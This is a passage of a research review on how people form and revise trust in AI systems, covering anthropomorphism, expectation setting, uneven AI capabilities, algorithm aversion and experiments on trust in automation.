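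Heyselaar also raises the possibility that her participants were polite to both machines. People now tend to assume that computers share information over the internet, so someone rating the tutor from the next room may have felt that it would find out. The results fit this idea fairly well, since both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the original polite group (5.6) and well above those of the franker one (4.5). But comparing ratings across three decades and two countries is weak evidence, and the Dutch participants may just have thought the tutor was decent. In the original experiment, another group gave their ratings on paper, which they wouldn't have expected the computer to see. Repeating that condition would have helped to settle the question, but Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

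Gambino and colleagues had proposed revising the theory three years before her replication. They agree that people often deal with machines mindlessly, by following social scripts. These are remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, such as ordering a beer. But they argue that people who have spent years with voice assistants and chatbots have learned separate scripts for machines. They cite evidence that people have different expectations for conversations with robots than for conversations with people, and that children behaved less socially towards robots that had failed to meet their expectations. On this view, Heyselaar's participants were still acting out of habit, but their script for a desktop computer did not include being polite to it.

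This proposal is plausible, but so far it can explain either result, since politeness to a machine can be attributed to a human script and a lack of politeness to a machine script. It can be tested only once somebody has worked out what the machine scripts contain, and Gambino and colleagues accept that this work has barely begun. Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially to machines, whatever their experience, looks too strong, but the weaker claim that people sometimes carry social habits over to machines still has a good deal of support.

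### From desktop computers to language models

A language model writes fluently, refers to itself as "I" and can speak aloud, so it offers many more social cues than the 1994 tutor did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still starts its discussion of politeness between people and these systems from the social-actors theory. However, politeness to a chatbot is harder to interpret, because someone who types "please" may hope for a better answer, whereas the 1994 participants had nothing to gain by flattering a computer. The survey reports that exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit and that the best level of politeness varies with language and culture, but users may not know that.

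Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, found a social habit that does seem to carry over to chatbots. They showed 327 students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student asks how long the cafeteria will be open, and the chatbot says another 30 minutes. She finds the doors locked and tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants tended to expect the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm and respond accordingly, although nothing in her words or tone gave it away and the chatbot couldn't have known the doors were locked. People make the same mistake about human listeners, because they find it hard to set aside what they know. About two-thirds of the students had extensive experience with chatbots, though far fewer had used the voice function much. Their mental model of the chatbot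 was wrong, but they could have made this mistake without thinking it had a mind.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly measured people's beliefs about the minds of language models in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 to what extent language models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

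The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 for the other groups. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. It came from higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while ratings for bodily capacities hardly changed. An emotional rating of 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so most people who watched the companion video did not think that language models have feelings, though they were a little less sure of this than the other groups.

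People who watched the companion video attributed more of a mind to the models than those who watched the tool video, but reported less trust in the models' output (4.31 against 4.77). Petrasch and Jucks cite another study in which attributing intelligence to a language model could make people more likely to rely on its advice, while attributing emotional experience to it could make them less likely to.

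Nine months later Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on reliance. In all four groups, participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

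### Does a humanlike manner raise trust?

Designers can change how a chatbot itself behaves, which is a more direct influence than a video about language models. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, mostly students, talk to a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the experimenters varied the chatbot's instructions to change how warm and how competent it was. Participants rated the chatbot on 7-point scales.

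Going from the least to the most warmth made the chatbot seem more human by 1.3 points and raised trust by 0.6. Competence had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but it raised trust by 2.3 points. The other participants talked to chatbots that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed it understood the user's state of mind. Seeming to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but did not increase trust.

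These results are fairly reassuring, because people mainly trusted the chatbot that gave better answers. Still, if the friendly wording didn't improve the answers, the extra 0.6 is what Jacovi and colleagues would call unwarranted trust. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only by questionnaire, so their results don't show whether participants would have acted on a warm chatbot's bad advice.

Some research on wording points the same way. According to *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a survey of humanlike design, saying "I" and using emotional language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky, but users are angrier when a system that talks like this lets them down. (Wording that expresses uncertainty has a different purpose, which is to show users when to doubt an answer.)

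Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 1,256 people used versions of a financial advice chatbot with different humanlike features. They based their analysis on how human each participant found the chatbot, rather than on which version the participant had used. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more and, through that trust, saw less risk in its advice. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the versions would have been, because the experimenters randomly assigned the features but not the participants' perceptions. People who already liked the chatbot may have described it as both more human and more trustworthy.

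Participants who found the chatbot more human saw less risk in following its advice if they knew little about finance, but more risk if they knew a lot. If the chatbot's humanlike manner was responsible, it reassured the people least able to recognise bad advice.

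## How do people decide what an AI system can do?

The analyst with the forty-page contract needs some idea of what her summarising tool does well before she can decide whether to check its work. Her first idea may come from the supplier's web page or a colleague's complaint. After that she learns from the tool's results, but only from the few she sees and has time to judge.

People also have expectations of an AI system before they are told anything about it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and guessed how many another player had got right. The other player was either a person or a language model, and a third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, this group guessed that a human player had beaten them by 0.8 questions and that an AI had beaten them by 3.0. They also expected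 the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic. Participants who saw the true scores adjusted their guesses mostly within the first four to six sets. After 16 sets, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above a person who had done equally well.

### What people hear before they start

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) describes an early experiment on setting expectations that used a deliberately disappointing product. The product was a copy of an email inbox that highlighted sentences proposing a meeting, and users could click a highlight to add the meeting to their calendars. People in early trials expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the experimenters set its accuracy at 50%.

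Kocielnik and colleagues tested two versions of a tool that highlights meeting requests in emails. Both got ten of 20 emails right, but one wrongly highlighted eight emails and missed two requests, while the other wrongly highlighted two and missed eight. The 325 participants in the main experiment preferred the version with more false alarms. They estimated its accuracy at about 71%, against 58% for the other version, and were more willing to use it (5.65 against 5.12 on a 7-point scale). Software designers generally believed that false alarms annoy people more than omissions do, and Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. They suggest that participants preferred more false alarms because a user can ignore a wrong highlight, but has to read carefully and schedule the meeting by hand if the tool misses a request.

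The rating scale partly explains the difference in perceived accuracy. It ran from "never" to "always" correctly detecting meetings, so users were in effect rating what share of meeting requests the tool found. The version with many false alarms found five of seven, or 71%, and its users' ratings were about right. The other version found five of 13, or 38%, and its users rated it too highly.

Before the task, some participants saw one of three designs meant to prepare them for mistakes: a dial showing the tool's true accuracy of 50%, a table of example sentences with the tool's verdict on each, or a slider for choosing between fewer and more detections. In a separate test, people who had seen the dial expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% for those who hadn't, so the dial removed well under half of the overestimate.

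The designs made people more willing to use the version that missed requests (5.23 against 4.56), but had no detectable effect on willingness to use the other version, which had disappointed people less. This result is tentative because the designs made no significant difference across the two versions together, and only 23 people used the version that missed requests without seeing a design first. The slider did best, but the experimenters had already decided which version each participant would get, so moving it apparently didn't change the errors participants went on to see. If so, the slider made people more accepting without making the tool any better, which is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust.

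Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to make expectations more accurate, but Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, deliberately misled two-thirds of their participants. They had 162 American workers each use one of six language models. OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family each supplied a weak, a middling and a strong model. Before starting, participants saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they would use. Another third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, so their model was oversold. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might believe she had GPT-5. The rest saw a description of a weaker model from the same family, so theirs was undersold.

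The descriptions affected what participants expected of the model. Before using it, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group at 4.79. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less (4.21 against 3.96 out of 5). Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards the oversold group had a lower opinion of their model than before and the undersold group had a higher one, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it. The descriptions influenced people who often used chatbots as much as people who didn't.

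The descriptions also changed how people wrote prompts, mainly in the task with the initials. Oversold participants sent many short messages in quick succession, mostly orders. Undersold participants sent fewer and longer messages and treated the task more as joint work. The phrases that oversold participants submitted were also about twice as close to the model's wording. However, Morabito and colleagues can't tell whether a description matters more in open-ended tasks or whether its effect builds over a session, because the initials task always came last.

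Stronger models produced better finished work, but the description made no significant difference to its quality. Morabito and colleagues contrast this with experiments on advice, in which a participant accepts or rejects an answer, so her trust directly affects whether she is right. In their own tasks, the model produced something usable regardless of how people felt about it.

They also examined what changed people's impressions of a model. Impressions improved when the model had met expectations and when participants had grown more confident about working with it, but the quality of the work did not predict the change. The grades for quality may have been too noisy to reveal a modest link. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. It is also unsurprising that people who said a model had exceeded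 their expectations rated it higher than before.

Morabito and colleagues advise companies against overselling a tool, since users will be disappointed. But in their study, users whose model had been oversold were disappointed and still thought better of it at the end than users whose model had been undersold. A vendor who only wants good ratings therefore has a reason to oversell. The same bias could distort public rankings based on users' votes, though less so if voters compare anonymous answers and can't guess which model wrote them.

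### Judging one answer by another

A person who has seen a language model answer a college physics question may expect it to do school arithmetic, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this pattern of inference the *human generalization function*. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

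To measure how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another, researchers asked them how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For example, if a model got a basic question about colours wrong, people tended to revise their expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a right answer made little difference.

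These inferences matter because people use them to decide what to delegate. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions, and its score is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

where p(x) is the share of question x in the test, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When people choose what to ask, the score becomes

Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of question x in the work they give to this particular model. A model can therefore do badly in use either because it gives wrong answers or because people ask it the wrong questions.

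Suppose an office has 100 tasks, 50 that look hard and 50 that look easy, and can choose between two models. If staff see Model A succeed at hard-looking tasks, they assume it can do the easy-looking ones too, so they delegate all 100. If they see Model B struggle with hard-looking tasks, they delegate only the 50 that look easy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 50 hard-looking tasks | 45 | 20 |
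| Successes on 50 easy-looking tasks | 30 | 48 |
| Successes on all 100 tasks | 75 | 68 |
| Tasks that staff delegate | 100 | 50 |
| Errors in delegated work | 25 | 2 |

Model A would win on a test of all 100 tasks, but a quarter of its work for the office is wrong, compared with one task in 25 for Model B. Model B also leaves staff with 50 tasks to do themselves, so the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct result adds 1 point and an error subtracts L points, Model A scores 75 − 25L and Model B scores 48 − 2L. Model B is better once L is above about 1.2, even if nobody does the remaining tasks. Staff with a good mental model of Model A would get better results from it, because they would delegate only the hard-looking tasks, on which it makes five errors, and do the easy-looking ones themselves.

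Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) if people delegate whenever they think a model is more likely than not to succeed. But it had the worst score (0.379) if mistakes are so serious that people delegate only when they are 99% sure the model will succeed.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The best model in the high-stakes case scored only 0.392, and each score was based on 500 pairs of questions, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. Vafa and colleagues also used a program trained on their survey to predict what people would believe, rather than observing people delegate tasks. Part of the effect comes from the measure itself, because a model that gives more right answers raises people's expectations more often, so they are more confident when it is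 wrong. But that could happen with real users too, and better models would prevent it only if their remaining mistakes also became easier to foresee.

### The jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" describes the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was new at the time, and some without it.

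On a set of tasks about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. But consultants with GPT-4 did worse on a business case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Without GPT-4, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with about 60% and 71% in the two groups that had it, an average drop of 19 percentage points. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the boundary between the two kinds of task was not obvious even to highly skilled workers. The experimenters chose the business case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result shows what can happen when people use AI for a task it does badly, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

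GPT-4 is long out of date, but AI abilities are still uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even as AI agents' scores on software tests climb steeply. What AI can do also changes as models improve, so a user who has learned where one model is weak may be wrong about the next.

Like the loan officer Jacovi and colleagues imagined, users can cope with an AI system's uneven performance if they can find out where it is reliable and where it isn't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same point to productivity. Small changes in the wording or format of a request can also change whether it succeeds, which makes it harder to learn where a model is reliable.

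### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People might judge AI by the standards they use for each other. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) use the term "human projection" for what they argue is people's assumption that AI will find the same tasks difficult as humans do.

The assumption works well for people. Suppose a strong maths pupil fails 1% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 10% and 90%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely to fail an easy question but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy question is much better evidence of weakness. Success on a hard question is likewise better evidence of strength than success on an easy one, because the strong pupil is five times as likely to get a hard question right.

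Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT, using 414 questions from school maths tests and the version available in August 2023. It got 82% of them right, more than the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of the questions however easy or hard people found them. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimate how much AI benefits them on simple tasks. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, seeing ChatGPT answer a hard question correctly raised participants' estimates more than seeing it answer an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy question lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one, though this difference was smaller.

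In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a maths question to a person or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. Human answers were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI's were right on 66% of both. It was best to give easy questions to people and hard ones to the AI, but many participants ended up giving every question to the AI, like the staff using Model A.

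Participants were more likely to choose the AI for all the questions when it seemed human. When it had a name and its answers appeared as though someone were typing them, 34% did so, compared with 15% when the experimenters described it as a "black box". The share who found the best policy was 55% with the humanlike AI and 73% with the "black box". A humanlike manner may therefore affect which tasks people delegate as well as how much they trust a system overall.

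Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers, which were either understandable mistakes or bizarre ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a bizarre one that a person would be less likely to make. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Far fewer in each group went on to use the chatbot (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 people and six). Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction to bizarre answers misguided, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the parents could not have known this, because they had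 seen only its failures.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off using a tool more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, from three boxes in a row to seven in a more complicated layout. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

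Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule it makes sense to bid what you think using the tool is worth, so the bids measure how willing people are to rely on it.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

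This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux, but the bids were a fairly insensitive measure. If a participant's prompts worked as well as those in the demonstration, a tool with one failure in ten would be worth 45 cents a turn, and one with five failures would be worth 25. Bids fell by only six cents in response to that 20-cent drop in value, so they could easily fail to reveal an effect of which diagrams the tool got wrong.

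Participants also had better information than those who saw a single answer from ChatGPT. They watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and then saw a summary, so they had a fair chance of noticing the pattern. Anyone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave their average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI with unusual strengths and weaknesses if they can tell what these are. People readily rely on calculators, for example, even though calculators can only do arithmetic.

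Even so, there were some signs of projection. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Perhaps people who follow the subject have learned not to expect AI to fail as a person would, but Anthis and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. So far, there is good evidence that how hard a task is for humans influences what people believe about AI after seeing a single result, but much less evidence that it influences how they use a tool whose pattern of errors they can see.

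### When the result is hard to read

In their maths experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether the AI's answer was right, and Anthis and colleagues gave theirs a summary of the tool's failures. Ordinary users often have to work out for themselves whether an AI has succeeded and, if it hasn't, whether the fault was the system's or their own. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Some wrote long prompts because they believed that more detail produces a more detailed answer, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot misses details in long ones. They had picked up these theories from trial and error, friends and social media, and none mentioned using guidance from AI companies.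 When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording. A user who does this may keep rewriting a request that the system can't fulfil, and learn little about its limits.

Some decisions have no correct answer because they depend on what the user wants. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices about money that involved risk, waiting, sharing with others or anticipating another player's move. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better than the rest.

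In a mathematical model of delegation, He and colleagues show that these errors can lead people to hand over decisions they would be better off making themselves. Making an AI's choices more like people's can even leave some users worse off, because they then delegate too much. People with unusual preferences may fare better because they are less likely to believe that the system shares those preferences.

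## How does trust change after successes and mistakes?

Suppose the analyst's tool summarises thirty contracts correctly, but she then finds that the thirty-first summary leaves out a penalty clause. She will probably trust the tool less, but it is harder to say whether her trust has fallen too far or how soon it should return. The earliest detailed evidence comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated dairy.

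### Faults in a milk plant

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee had people operate a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to heat the milk enough to make it safe without overheating it. They could run equipment such as the pumps by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and they repeatedly rated how much they trusted the automation. The experimenters introduced faults, some brief and some persistent, that made a pump run at a different rate from the one set.

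John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the pattern, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is current trust, T* is the level it is heading for, and τ determines how quickly it gets there. For example, suppose an operator's trust is 8 out of 10, a lasting fault would justify a 4, and each trial closes half of the remaining gap. Her trust will then be 6 after one trial, 5 after two and 4.5 after three. The largest drop comes first, but she trusts the pump too much for a while. If engineers repair it, she will trust it too little for a while.

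Trust recovered after a brief pump fault. When the fault lasted, trust fell until the operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it, then rose even though the pump was still faulty. That makes sense, because operators can compensate for errors they can predict.

However, trust did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that this was partly because operators who had taken over a pump could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. Conversely, someone with high trust may miss occasional faults and go on trusting the automation, since John Lee found that operators checked it more often when they distrusted it. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up with one using the automation all the time and the other never using it.

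Later evidence on trust recovery is mixed. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, cites driving studies in which trust recovered fully, and concludes from her own experiments that error-free use can restore trust after a fault. Trust may recover more easily in a partly automated car than in the dairy because the person in the car keeps watching it drive.

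One well-known result from the dairy experiments has not been replicated. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators' trust depended first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), dependability was the best predictor of trust. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The result casts doubt on the order in which trust develops, rather than on the finding that faults reduce it. But the samples were small. Jieun Lee's first replication had only 12 participants, which was more than the original study had.

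### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automatic pump may still use it if she thinks she would do worse herself. In John Lee's second experiment, operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the automation was higher than their confidence in their own control, and manual control when it was lower. Liao's model of reliance uses the same comparison.

The statistical model that John Lee fitted to these choices has roughly this form:

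automation use now = a × (use on the last trial) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for a model of human behaviour, although some of the fit must come from the first term, since people tend to keep doing what they were already doing. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and showed that the personal biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

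Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances ruined their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and they kept control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. In another study that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

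Self-confidence also affects how people react to errors. When a car's navigation aid made mistakes, trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. It was reasonable for drivers who knew the city to rely on the aid less, because they could use their own knowledge instead. It is less clear why their trust also fell further, though they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

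### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their 2015 experiments, participants made forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on the students' applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate each one was. Others made practice forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the experiments meant their own.

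Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in the task about business students, and 90–97% more in a task that involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

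Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then revised their estimates. Everyone saw the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. The results were similar when participants forecast how popular songs would be or whether one person would be attracted to another.

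Both sets of results are consistent with people thinking well of an algorithm until they see it fail. Logg and her colleagues didn't show participants the algorithm making mistakes, whereas the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared mainly among participants who had watched the model err.

The studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Most of the 2015 participants chose between the model and their own judgment, while Logg and her colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with other people. Appreciation weakened when their participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The dairy experiments would lead us to expect this, since people who are confident in their own judgment are less likely to choose the algorithm over it.

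It probably also matters that the 2015 participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, while people who receive advice can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. In 2018 Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly.

Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported in 2019 that people also trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective.

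### Is the reluctance shrinking?

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies that compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human doing the same job. The studies had about 119,000 participants, and the paper used "AI" broadly, to include forecasting algorithms and chatbots. On average, people were slightly less accepting of AI, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). If you picked one person's rating of the AI and another's rating of the human at random, the human would have the higher rating about 54% of the time.

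The results also varied widely around the average. The middle half ranged from −0.43, a clear preference for humans, to +0.26, a moderate preference for AI. Acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI acted with little human intervention than when it only gave advice, which supports the idea that all-or-nothing choices encourage aversion. It was also 0.20 lower for tasks that involved moral judgement and 0.23 lower for those that involved private information, but 0.48 higher when participants believed the AI was more capable than a person at the task.

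Acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations with each year of publication. At that rate, the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.009, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Li and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the studies, but AI systems have also improved, so we can't tell from the trend whether people have become more favourable to AI of the same quality.

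It also provides little evidence about mistakes, because Li and colleagues did not record whether participants had watched the AI fail. They did record whether the AI was reliable, which had no detectable effect on acceptance. People may be growing more willing to try AI without becoming more tolerant of its errors.

### How much should one mistake count?

One failure damages trust more than one success improves it, and people often cite this as a sign of bias. To check whether it is, we can work out how a person who followed the rules of probability would respond.

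Suppose the analyst's experience of a tool is equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures. If she thinks its accuracy stays the same from one contract to the next, she should expect it to be right 8/10 = 80% of the time. After one more result, her estimate becomes

- after a failure: 8/11 ≈ 73%
- after a success: 9/11 ≈ 82%

The failure lowers her estimate by about 7 percentage points, while the success raises it by only about 2. This is fair to the tool, because she already expected it to succeed and so learns little from another success. If she expects success with probability m and her experience is worth n observations, a failure lowers her estimate by m/(n + 1) and a success raises it by (1 − m)/(n + 1). The drop is therefore m/(1 − m) times as large as the rise, which is 4 times when m is 80% and 19 times when m is 95%.

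The difference also keeps her estimate stable. She expects the small rise four times in five and the large fall once in five, so they cancel out on average. If her estimate moved by the same amount after successes and failures, it would keep drifting above 80% even when the tool was right 80% of the time.

Recovery should be slow as well. After the failure, she needs four successes in a row to return to 80% (12/15). The calculation may also help explain a finding that Lee and See cite, that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they discover it isn't, because a higher expectation can drop further.

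To show that someone has overreacted, a researcher therefore needs to know both how high the person's expectation was and how strong it was. If a user expects a tool to succeed 80% of the time, one failure should lower that to 40% if the expectation rests on the equivalent of one observation, but by less than one point if it rests on the equivalent of 100. The researcher could ask users in advance how they would respond to each result, then compare their answers with what they do later. The researcher could also check whether a user's expectation is still below 80% after the failure has been followed by more than four successes, though this could be sensible if the user suspects that an update has made the tool worse.

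Comparing people's reactions to the same mistake by a person and by an AI is less conclusive than it looks. Kelly and colleagues' participants expected an AI to score higher and more consistently than a person. People who expect this have good reason to lower their estimate more after the AI's error, because they started with a higher estimate and take the error as evidence about more of its work.

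In the 2015 experiments, some participants saw both the model's record and the human's, and still tended to avoid the model although it had done better. This is stronger evidence of bias than a larger reaction to failure is. The calculation doesn't justify avoiding the model in this case, because a sensible person would compare the two records and choose the better one, even if it was bad.

### Changing tasks with the same assistant

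Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used this kind of benchmark in an experiment with 240 American adults. Participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In every round they could answer on their own or delegate to a simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer even if they hadn't delegated, so unlike the dairy operators, they could see how the automation performed without relying on it. After each round, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

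Before each task, participants also said what their estimate would become if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who started at 80% and said she would move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one would be giving her initial estimate the weight of about ten observations. Biswas and colleagues used these answers to calculate how far each later result should have moved each participant's estimate.

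Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far (0.52) as the calculation required. Biswas and colleagues call this conservatism, a tendency to change one's mind too little. The figure may exaggerate the effect, because answers to hypothetical questions are a noisy measure of how firmly someone holds a belief, and noise in a benchmark usually makes people's responses appear weaker than they are. Only 3,430 of the changes in belief passed the strictest quality checks, though looser checks gave similar results.

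The analysis also combined successes and failures, so it can't test the central claim about algorithm aversion, that people give too much weight to an AI's mistakes compared with its successes.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants started each new task about 3 points higher for every additional 10 points of belief in the AI at the end of the previous one. Someone who left the picture questions at 90% would begin travel planning about 15 points higher than someone who left grammar at 40%. In the dairy, by contrast, distrust of one function of a pump spread to the pump's other functions but not to independent equipment. Users may see a chat assistant that does everything through one window as a single machine, like the pump, rather than as a set of independent ones.

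Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict. Participants believed they were using the same assistant, and it is reasonable to think that a system good at one task may be good at another. They could not have known that the experimenters had set its accuracy separately for each task.

As in the dairy study, participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Each effect remained after the researchers accounted for the other.

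### Confidently wrong

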